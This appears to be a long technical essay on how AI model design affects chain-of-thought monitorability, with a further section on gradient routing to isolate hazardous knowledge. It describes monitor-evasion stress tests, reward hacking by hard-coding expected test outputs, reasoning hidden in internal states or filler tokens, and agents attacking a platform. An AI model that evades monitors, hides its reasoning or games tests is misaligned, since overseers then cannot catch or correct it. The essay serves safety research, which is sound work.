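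The only figure available is the statement quoted earlier from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra, and ordinary scaling at the 22% a year estimated earlier would have doubled depth in that time. As Raschka notes, Astra could have twice as many ordinary layers.

But the statement compares Astra with GPT-4, while the drop in monitorability is relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. A model half as deep as GPT-4 and one twice as deep would both fit the description, despite a fourfold difference in depth. Without a figure for Sol's depth, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much deeper Astra is than the model it replaced.

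Raschka favours the simpler explanation that more capable models make fewer mistakes and so need less text to correct them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, yet few people would call Sol much less interpretable because of this. Raschka's explanation fits OpenAI's finding that most of the gap comes from shorter reasoning, but it doesn't explain why Astra's reasoning left out the patient's influence even when Astra wrote at length.

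Greater capability might also explain the improved control over reasoning, which began before Astra. The odds that a model followed an instruction about its reasoning rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol (0.017 to 0.19) and about eightfold from Sol to Astra (0.19 to 1.56). By this measure, Astra's improvement was no larger than the previous one, so it doesn't need a special explanation.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't account for the change in control. It found that control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written reasoning. It is also fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning. However, it hasn't published an experiment that would let others check these conclusions. Its statement about architecture also covers only control, not the ability to solve problems without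 writing, which depth would most plausibly affect.

*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend, so recurrent depth or some other change may have contributed. Sheffield and colleagues also call the cause unclear. As they note, the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor, but it is also consistent with depth playing almost no part. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise similar models, one with looping and one without, and give both the same monitorability tests.

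### What a wider channel buys

Developers have good reason to be interested in designs that pass more information between steps. The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, developed at Microsoft, gives one of the clearest measures of the benefit. An ordinary model discards the final state of its top layer after choosing a token. This one feeds that state back into the bottom layer together with the token:

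input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the previous top-layer state, e is the embedding of the token just written, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each input number into a gate between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If an entry of W_H h is 2, a token that sets its gate to 0.9 lets through 1.8, and one that sets it to 0.1 lets through 0.2. The model still writes ordinary text, but the text now controls how much of the hidden state returns to the bottom layer, instead of being the only thing that returns.

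The extra step adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate each token, but it makes training harder. Transformers normally train on every position of a text at once, because all the tokens are already available. With feedback, position 500 needs the final state from position 499, which needs the one from 498, and so on. The researchers avoid processing positions one at a time by running the whole text through the model more than once. After an ordinary first pass, they shift every final state one position to the right, combine it with the token there and run all the positions again.

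A second pass trains the model for one step of feedback and a third trains it for two, but a real response may need thousands of steps. In one run, a model trained with one or two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. When the researchers used three passes for 3% of the training batches, the model stayed stable for at least 30 steps. They don't know exactly why so few passes are enough.

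In that run, 75% of the batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, an average of 0.75 + 2 × 0.22 + 3 × 0.03 = 1.28 passes, so training took roughly 28% more computation than usual. The models, which had about a billion parameters, performed about as well as ordinary ones trained on 1.5 times as much text. If the same schedule produces that gain, an ordinary model needs about 1.5 / 1.28 = 1.17 times as much training compute to match it. When the models also processed the prompt two or three times, they matched ordinary models trained on twice as much text, which raises the compute ratio to about 1.56. The saving in text may matter more than the saving in compute to a developer who is running out of good training data.

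The researchers state that their design adds no asymptotic depth, because an ordinary model's computation also grows with every token it writes. But the ordinary model's added computation includes steps that pass through readable text. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, a 40-layer model of this kind that writes 1,000 tokens has a hidden chain about 40,000 layers long, while an ordinary one has a chain of 40. Training also sends gradients back through the hidden states from one pass to the previous one, so it can turn those states into whatever private code works best.

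Before instruction tuning, the model solved maths problems with less written reasoning and no loss of accuracy. Raschka points out that this effect disappeared after instruction tuning, and that the experiment didn't test whether the shorter reasoning was less faithful. The design has so far shown clear gains in performance, but nobody has measured its effect on oversight.

Looping offers a smaller advantage than press reports suggest. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison called SMELT, which kept compute per token, number of weights and memory for stored keys and values about equal. In models with up to 54 billion parameters, looping reduced the training compute needed for a given loss by 6.8% to 18%, so a developer who avoids looping needs 7% to 22% more compute to reach the same loss.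 Nanbeige's developers also found that a third loop added little and made training less stable, which suggests that the first extra loop provides most of the benefit.

On these figures, keeping text as the only way back to the early layers adds far less compute than weight-sparse training, which multiplies compute by at least 100. But even 10% of the cost of a frontier model is a large sum, and the advantage of hidden computation could grow as researchers improve these designs. Kahn notes that developers also have an incentive to hide reasoning because competitors can train their own models on the reasoning a model writes out, and hidden reasoning is harder to copy.

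### Proposals for reporting on architecture

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, reading chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what the agents had done. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications.

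A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies could report. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. That includes prototypes a company uses only internally, because an unsuitable design is easier to abandon early.

For these models, companies would publish an approximate range for opaque serial depth, and outside evaluators would verify it. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators could interview employees instead of seeing the designs. Employees would also have a way to tell the evaluators about false claims. Companies would disclose whether their agents exchange internal vectors or store them as memories.

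Redwood suggests another measure based on what a model can do without written reasoning. Suppose that each 10-point gain on a general capability index has usually come with a 4-point gain on the same index without written reasoning. A new design that gained 8 points without written reasoning for the same 10-point overall gain would deserve a closer look. This comparison separates the effect of the design from the effect of greater capability. Separating the two is the main difficulty in interpreting Astra.

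Companies would also run stress tests and give outside experts the full results. In one type of test, a model does an ordinary task while secretly trying to complete a harmful one, and monitors try to catch it. The testers first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitors. They need the training because a model that recognises a test might deliberately perform badly at evasion. Redwood suggests repeating the exercise about every six months.

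Finally, each company would publish a policy stating which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

Redwood acknowledges that this would reveal some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies it. Companies may disagree, especially if they have to disclose how much research they devote to unreleased designs. Interviews would limit what companies reveal, but they are a weak way to verify a measure that can depend on small technical details. An employee could truthfully say that a model runs ten loops per token without mentioning that the loops share stored keys and values, which can make the hidden chain hundreds of times longer.

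Depth is also an incomplete measure, as Redwood itself says. If Pachocki's figure is right, a report on Astra's depth might have looked unremarkable even though the model had become substantially harder to monitor. The stress tests would have been more informative, and OpenAI's own tests did reveal the problem.

Sheffield and colleagues observe that stress testers who train a model too little may miss what it can do, while those who train it heavily may teach it something new. A model could also try to manipulate the results. In one test, Astra's score went down when OpenAI asked it to be less monitorable, but didn't go up when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable. This is mildly reassuring because a model would need to raise its score to appear safer than it is.

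The proposal is voluntary and doesn't set a maximum depth or a minimum level of monitorability. OpenAI has said it won't let monitoring degrade beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The system card doesn't specify that limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to it.

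## Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

A model can write out its reasoning in full and still not use it. When the model produces the answer, its attention heads can access the question as well as the reasoning, so it may compute the answer directly from the question. Developers can prevent this by masking the question while the model produces the answer, or by training the model to answer from the reasoning alone.

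Let Q be the question, R the reasoning and A the answer. The aim is a chain

Q → R → A

in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. In terms of probabilities,

p(A | Q, R) = p(A | R)

If the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning, then once you know the reasoning, knowing the question doesn't help you predict the answer. Suppose a model writes the same reasoning, word for word, for two versions of a question, one of which includes a hint that the answer is B. If it answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint affected the answer other than through the written reasoning.

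Ordinary attention lets an answer token read every earlier token, including the prompt, so the answer can bypass the written reasoning. *Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) calls this the "Attention–Markov Incompatibility", because in a Markov chain each step depends only on the one before. The paper accepts the direct link from prompt to answer and uses it to shorten the reasoning. Its training method penalizes each reasoning token according to how improbable it is under a separate language model, which discourages repeating information from the prompt. In one small model, this shortened the reasoning by about 24% and raised average accuracy by 1.5 points. Reasoning shortened this way may be harder to oversee, because it is less likely to be complete on its own.

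### How early models settle on an answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer from only the first part of its reasoning. They used three methods: training a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), making the model answer immediately, and asking a monitor which answer the model had reached in the text so far. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the first two methods often predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer from the start, well before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The contrast was weaker for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

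In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked less than half as often per step in these responses as in the others, so these changes of course do seem to reflect real uncertainty. Stopping the model once the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy.

Models may also decide on actions early. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues could predict whether a model would call a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the model's activations towards the opposite decision changed what it did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model's reasoning then often justified the new decision.

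A model that decides early could still write its decision into the reasoning and read it back from there, so an early decision doesn't prove that the answer bypasses the text. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether answers depended on the text by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time, leaving the question readable, and asking for the answer again. GPT-5.4 changed its answer after 0.1% of deletions when judging whether film reviews were positive, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so after 1.7% of deletions on medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning "decorative".

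That conclusion is too strong, because deleting a sentence also leaves the answer unchanged if another sentence supports it. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a rate of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning, but two are enough, since either one still gives the answer when the other loses a sentence.

The study's main counterexample, OpenAI's o4-mini, is also doubtful. It changed its answer after 88% of deletions on the film reviews. But when given the review with a single sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between two options would match about half the time, so the software probably often failed to get a readable answer. The study is reasonable evidence that many models rarely need any particular sentence of their reasoning, but not that they ignore their reasoning.

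### Hiding the question from the answer

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, July 2026) combined special training with a mask. The researchers collected reasoning from a stronger model, kept the examples with correct answers, and made three altered versions of each.

| Training examples | What the model sees | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The question | The reasoning and the right answer |
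| Altered reasoning | The question, with reasoning that leads to a wrong answer | That wrong answer |
| Misleading question | The question with a false hint, and the original reasoning | The right answer |
| Missing question | The original reasoning | The right answer |

The training loss adds up one term for each row, averaged over the examples:

L = −log p(R, A | Q) − log p(A′ | Q, R′) − log p(A | Q′, R) − log p(A | R)

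Here R′ is the altered reasoning, A′ the wrong answer it supports, and Q′ the question with the false hint. Only the first term trains the model to write reasoning. The other three apply only to the answer tokens, so the model learns to follow bad reasoning when given it, but not to write it.

At inference, the trained model writes its reasoning as usual. When it then writes the answer, a mask stops answer tokens from attending to question tokens in every layer and head. The options of a multiple-choice question stay visible. For true-or-false questions, the mask hides only 80% of the question's tokens, because otherwise it may be unclear which claim the model must judge.

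The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The last three columns show how often the answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with "...", replaced it with reasoning that supports a different answer, or kept the reasoning but replaced the question.

| Version | Accuracy | Reasoning replaced with "..." | Different reasoning | Different question |
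|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 96.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 99.4% | 23.0% |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 96.8% | 1.8% |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 63.6% | 97.6% | 0.2% |

The original model followed altered reasoning 96% of the time, but it rarely needed its own reasoning to answer. The question and the reasoning normally lead to the same answer, so the model can use either. The mask removes the question, and it accounts for most of the change in the table.

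The test itself produces some of that change. With the question masked and the reasoning replaced by dots, the model has little information except the answer options, and a random guess among four would differ from the original answer 75% of the time. The test's design also contributes to the main result, a combined faithfulness score that was on average 37% higher than the best competing method's across three models and four sets of questions.

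The mask appears to reduce accuracy only slightly. CASE averaged 74.9%, compared with 70.3% for the original models, but it had also been fine-tuned on similar questions, so comparing the trained model with and without the mask is fairer. The mask lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 94.4% on ARC-Easy and from 88.8% to 86.8% on the harder ARC-Challenge. With 500 questions each, these differences could be due to chance. All these tasks have short answers. A mask would probably reduce accuracy more if the answer had to quote or edit a long document in the prompt.

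### What the reasoning tokens still carry

The mask removes the direct link, but the model computed its internal states at the reasoning tokens while reading the question. This is the two-step path that lets a web page reach a decision through a summary. If h stands for those states, Wang and colleagues prove that

p(A | Q, h) = p(A | h)

The chain requires the same to be true of R, the text, which can hold far less information than the stored keys and values. Wang and colleagues count anything in those keys and values as having passed through the reasoning, which is too loose a standard for an overseer who can read only the text.

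Substituting a different question can reveal this leak because it changes the states but not the text. On ARC-Easy, almost nothing leaked. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need background knowledge, the substitution changed 22.6% of the trained model's answers without the mask and 65% when the mask hid the entire question. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the model no longer having the information it needed to identify which claim to judge.

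Confusion alone can't explain the 65% figure. If the question had no influence, the two answers would be independent draws from the same distribution, and if the only options were "true" and "false", they would differ at most half the time. Unless many responses were neither "true" nor "false", information about the question was still reaching the answer, most likely through the states at the reasoning tokens.

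### Passing on only the text

Deleting the question also closes this route. The software discards all internal states and gives the model only the reasoning text, so p(A | Q, R) = p(A | R) by construction.

Wang and colleagues tried deleting the question with their trained model and concluded that masking works better. On ARC-Easy, accuracy was 93.8% with deletion and 94.4% with masking, a difference of three questions. Substituting a different question changed 20.2% of the answers with deletion, compared with 0.2% with masking. But a deleted question can't affect the answer, so the 20.2% must come from something else, such as different answer options or random sampling, and isn't evidence that deletion is less faithful.

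Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models specifically to work without the question. The model reads the question and writes a short piece of reasoning, usually limited to between 50 and 150 tokens. It then has to predict the answer from that text alone. The reward is

reward = ln p(A | R) − ln p₀(A | R₀)

where p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model and R₀ is the reasoning that copy wrote. If the trained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the copy gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A penalty for departing from the original model's way of writing discourages private codes.

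| Test | Before training | Trained, answer can read the question | Trained, answer reads only the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| GSM8K (longer maths problems) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average but by 13 on MMLU, perhaps because 150 tokens leave little room to restate a question and its options. On the addition task, the reasoning clearly became more useful to a reader. Before training, Llama listed the numbers and then gave a wrong total, but after training it wrote out a running sum that anyone could check.

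The researchers also deleted or garbled parts of the reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, this lowered accuracy by 25 points more for the model without the question than for the model with it. That is unsurprising, since the model with the question could still use it. Llama's reasoning also became more helpful to other models as training went on, even to the much weaker GPT-2, which is better evidence. This makes it unlikely that Llama was writing in a sophisticated private code, although reasoning that simply stated the answer would also help GPT-2.

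Written reasoning that only stated the answer would also be enough to predict it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and write a justification afterwards. They claim only that the text is sufficient to predict the answer, not that it is fully faithful to how the model reached it.

### Closing the shortcut only during training

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) leaves the question readable when the model is in use. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its reasoning and answer normally, and only the step that updates the weights changes. In one version, a mask hides the prompt from the answer during this step. Another leaves the forward pass alone but stops gradients from flowing through the links between the answer and the prompt. A third lets only the reasoning tokens change the weights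 directly, and a fourth disturbs the model's internal states for the prompt.

One experiment rewarded models for repairing code to pass a set of visible tests. The models learned to hard-code the expected outputs, so they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. With ordinary training, the models almost never revealed this trick in their reasoning, and blocking gradients didn't help. The other three versions didn't stop the cheating, but they made the models reveal it much more often, which would help a monitor that reads the text.

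In a model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers tested only the version that learns from the reasoning tokens, because the masks took too much computation. This was partly because masks don't work with the fast attention software that developers normally use. The tested version matched ordinary training on maths problems. It followed wrong hints about as often, but the hint appeared in its reasoning in about 90% of those cases, whereas ordinary training made such mentions rarer over time. This is a useful gain in transparency with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the written reasoning, since the finished model can still answer directly from the prompt.

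### Computing at meaningless tokens

An answer may depend on the presence of reasoning tokens but not on their meaning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told 13 models to answer immediately, and in some runs inserted filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. The filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no clue to the answer. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic, but some other models did not improve.

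Filler also helped Claude follow a second instruction, to write "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Its success rate on those problems rose from 33.5% to 44.5%. This hidden task is very simple, because the last digits of the two numbers determine whether the product is odd. Filler made no significant difference with harder rules.

The researchers tested whether filler tokens help because the model works on the problem at those tokens. They masked the filler in the open model Qwen3-235B so that it couldn't attend to anything before it. Without example problems in the prompt, accuracy on multiplication was 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with filler and 60.7% with masked filler. The model could not have computed anything about the particular question at the masked tokens, so this gain must have another cause, perhaps a change in token positions or in how attention spreads over the text. Narrower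 masks, which blocked only the question or only the other filler tokens, changed accuracy by less than 3 points, too little to identify a mechanism.

The result may not apply to Claude, whose gain was much larger and mostly disappeared when the filler came before the question. This would be expected if Claude works on the problem at the filler tokens, but outsiders can't test that by masking attention because the model is closed. On another task, counting variables in code, a probe predicted the right answer from Qwen's states at a list of animal names 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Meaningless tokens can therefore hold information about a problem, and CASE leaves this channel open.

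### What only a change to the text can show

A complete mask ensures that the model cannot use the question directly when it produces the answer. Testing whether the answer depends on the written reasoning requires changing that reasoning. In a running sum, for example, an overseer could change "95" to "96", delete the question, and have the model process the edited text from the beginning. If the final total also rises by one, the model used that number. The model has to recompute its internal states because the old ones could still hold the original value.

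Such a test covers only the edits someone tries, and the results of crude edits are hard to interpret. Replacing all the reasoning with filler shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which part matters. The filler itself can also affect the result. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single "..." because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

Masking the reasoning instead of editing it can also be misleading. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. Hiding the reasoning from the answer affected Qwen less, which made the model that acknowledged the hint more often appear to depend less on its reasoning.

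Changing the reasoning tests only whether the answer depends on it. A model that decides first and then writes a convincing argument for its decision can pass every such test, because its final answer still depends on the argument. To find out why the model wrote that argument, researchers have to change the question, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the reasoning mentions using it.

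## Training separate modules to hold separate capabilities

Gradient routing limits which weights each piece of training data can update, so that a capability is concentrated in one region of the model, which the developer can later delete. An attention mask, by contrast, controls what information a model can access but does not change its knowledge.

The usual alternative is to filter the training data, which depends on the filter's accuracy. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology texts, but more than half of the texts it flags are harmless, and using it removes over 8% of the training data. Filtering also produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities, so a developer who also wants a version with virology knowledge for a vetted laboratory has to train it separately.

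### Choosing which weights an example may change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method as a small change to the backward pass. Ordinary training finds the gradient g at a component v by adding up contributions from every component u that v feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight α, which depends on the example's label:

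g(v) = Σ over u of α(v, u) × g(u) × ∂u/∂v

A weight of 1 gives ordinary training, and a weight of 0 blocks the update. The forward pass doesn't change, so the whole network helps predict every example, but only the parts whose updates aren't blocked learn from it.

A toy model with two weights shows the effect. Its prediction is c + m, where c belongs to the core and m to a removable module. Both weights start at 0, and the right answer for every virology example is 1. Ordinary training raises both weights equally until each reaches ½. If virology examples can change only m, m rises to 1 and c stays at 0, so deleting the module returns the prediction to 0.

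In a language model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed the updates for one token, "California", to one channel of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that channel were "California" and its variants, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, whose updates the researchers had not routed. Adding a single number to the channel also steered the model towards writing about California.

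### Why unlabelled data settles in the same place

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that the routed examples create features in the chosen region that also help the model predict related unlabeled text. This reduces the prediction error on that text, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it.

Suppose half the virology examples in the toy model have no label and may change both weights. The module then learns from every example and the core from only half of them, so m ends at ⅔ and c at ⅓. If a developer instead filtered the data by discarding the labelled half and trained the core on the rest, c would reach 1. Routing keeps much more of the knowledge out of the core than filtering does, though not all of it.

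This explanation holds only if the module is active when the model reads unlabelled text. For comparison, an older design called DEMix gives each subject its own expert and runs only that expert. Cloud and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and tried to remove the ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When some labels were missing, deleting DEMix's forest expert made the model better at forest stories, because the general expert had learned from the unlabelled ones. Gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, but the model also became worse at other stories.

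In a test on virology, the neurons chosen to store knowledge of the subject also came to store something the whole model needed. The team used a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts from a benchmark on malicious use, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then repaired the model with brief training on web text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. After that, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology texts and 0.03 higher on web text.

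### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues' version reduces this damage by training the model to work without the removable part. In each layer of a 254-million-parameter model, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons. How they then train the model depends on the label.

| Training text | Active in the forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
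| Labelled as the topic to remove | Whole model | Only the set-aside weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All weights |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Everything except the set-aside weights | Everything except the set-aside weights |

Selective gradient masking also places its masks differently. It computes all the gradients normally, then discards the forbidden weight updates. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations, which stops the error signal from travelling further back and so distorts the updates of earlier layers. Blocking them there also lets the forbidden text change the matrices that write each block's output into the residual stream.

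The researchers trained the model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared it with models trained on filtered data. A weak filter dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. They compared the losses by working out how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well. On biology, the masked model matched an ordinary one trained with 99% less compute, so masking removed slightly more than the two filters, which scored 95% and 96%. On the neighbouring sciences, the figures were 38% for masking, 7% for weak filtering and 67% for strict filtering.

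On general knowledge, the masked model matched an ordinary one trained with 5% less compute (the paper's introduction gives this figure as 6%). The gap between masking and filtering is larger, because filtering let models use the compute it freed to train on more general text. The weakly filtered model matched an ordinary one trained with 10% more compute, so a masked model would need about 1.10 / 0.95 ≈ 1.16 times as much compute to catch up with it.

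To test how well the method copes with missing labels, the team trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. The researchers define leakage into the shared weights as the ratio of these two numbers:

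leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With masking, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

These leakage figures are probably too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign very low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if much of the knowledge remains. The researchers corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting one number per vocabulary entry, but not when they measured leakage. Spanish also has many words that English doesn't, which should make the two languages easier to separate than dangerous and ordinary biology.

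The relearning test is stronger evidence that the knowledge was mostly gone. The team fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other text until the models predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
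| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would have to supply roughly two thirds of that amount. The masked model was slightly less capable overall at the start, which could have slowed its relearning. Compared with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the masked model recovered faster at first and then at about the same rate. Some of the biology was apparently easier to restore than it would be in a model that had never learned it.

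A developer might also want to keep the full model for trusted users. This works poorly with the standard settings, because even before deletion the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. With looser masking, the full model was as good at biology as an ordinary one trained with 30% less compute, and deletion still reduced it to the level of one trained with 88% less.

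### A core with modules that switch on and off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for exactly this purpose. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each feed-forward block consists of a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted topic, and its output is a sum:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

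Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, GRAM uses the label on each batch of text to determine which modules run, rather than a learned router as in a mixture of experts. After training, the developer chooses which modules run, and can remove a capability by switching its module off or deleting it. Attention heads and embeddings belong to the core, so every configuration shares them.

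Two probabilities control the training.

| Batch | Active | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module with a probability called core robustness | Everything active |
| Text on a restricted topic | The core and that topic's module | The module always, and the core with a probability called auxiliary spread |

Core robustness prepares the core, the general part of the model, to work with or without a module. Auxiliary spread determines how much the core may learn from restricted text. At 0, the core never learns from text labelled restricted. Higher values make the model more competent on those topics, but more of the capability remains in the core when the module is off.

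### Measuring a capability in compute

To compare models, Roland and colleagues use a measure they call the compute ratio. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data, record its loss on each topic as training proceeds, and fit a curve to the results:

L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Running the curve backwards gives the step at which the baseline reached any particular loss, written L⁻¹(loss). The compute ratio is then

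compute ratio = L⁻¹(the model's loss) / L⁻¹(the baseline's final loss)

Suppose the baseline finishes 10,000 steps with a loss of 3.0 on virology, and the fit gives s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1. A second model has a loss of 3.2 with its virology module off. The baseline reached that loss after 10,000 × (3.0 / 3.2)^10 ≈ 5,200 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.52. With the module off, the second model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did just over halfway through training.

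A model can't realistically score 0 on virology papers after virology is removed, because much of their text is ordinary grammar and vocabulary. The fair comparison is with a model that was never trained on virology, which also scores well above 0.

The measure shows the trade-offs between the two probabilities. On a set of children's stories, raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general topics, from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on, and from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose module was off. With core robustness at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general topics with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never run on general text. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were around 0.93. At 1, the model scored only 0.79 with all modules off, because the core had come to depend on having one on.

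### One training run against five

The stories test used two million short stories on 48 topics. Four of the topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules in a 26-million-parameter model. For comparison, the researchers trained five models on filtered data, one that excluded all four topics and four that each included just one of them. They also tried LoRA, which adds small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to a frozen model, in this case one trained only on the other topics. Another method, MaxEnt, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics.

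| Method | General topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matches the filtered models in every column. Fine-tuning on a small sample of the removed topics, shown in the last column, almost completely undoes MaxEnt's removal. The LoRA models score lowest on the removed topics, but they also score noticeably worse on general ones.

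One story begins with a boy who wakes to a strange whirring noise. GRAM continued it with a small alien in his yard when the alien module was on. When the module was off, the model still wrote a coherent story, but the boy saw tiny robots working in the fields instead of the alien that the opening clearly suggests.

The next test used more realistic data and a model with 800 million parameters. The general text was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four restricted topics, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code. The general text included scientific papers in the same format so that any differences would reflect the subject rather than the layout.

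GRAM again came close to matching five filtered models, using a fifth of their combined training compute. With its module on, virology reached a compute ratio of about 0.98. Each module added 49 million parameters, so all four made the model about a quarter larger, though modules that are off use no compute. Raising m from 0 to 1 gradually restored performance on a module's topic and left general performance unchanged.

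In this test, the general weights also learned from about half of the virology batches because auxiliary spread was 0.5, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes those weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text. GRAM as tested therefore doesn't keep labelled text out of the general weights. Removing the virology module still matched filtering, which is encouraging.

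LoRA is simpler than GRAM and did about as well here, but GRAM's modules have the advantage of working together. With all four on, the model scored about the same on virology as with the virology module alone, while combining four LoRA adapters made the model worse at every topic. Four modules that can be turned on or off independently give 16 configurations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each.

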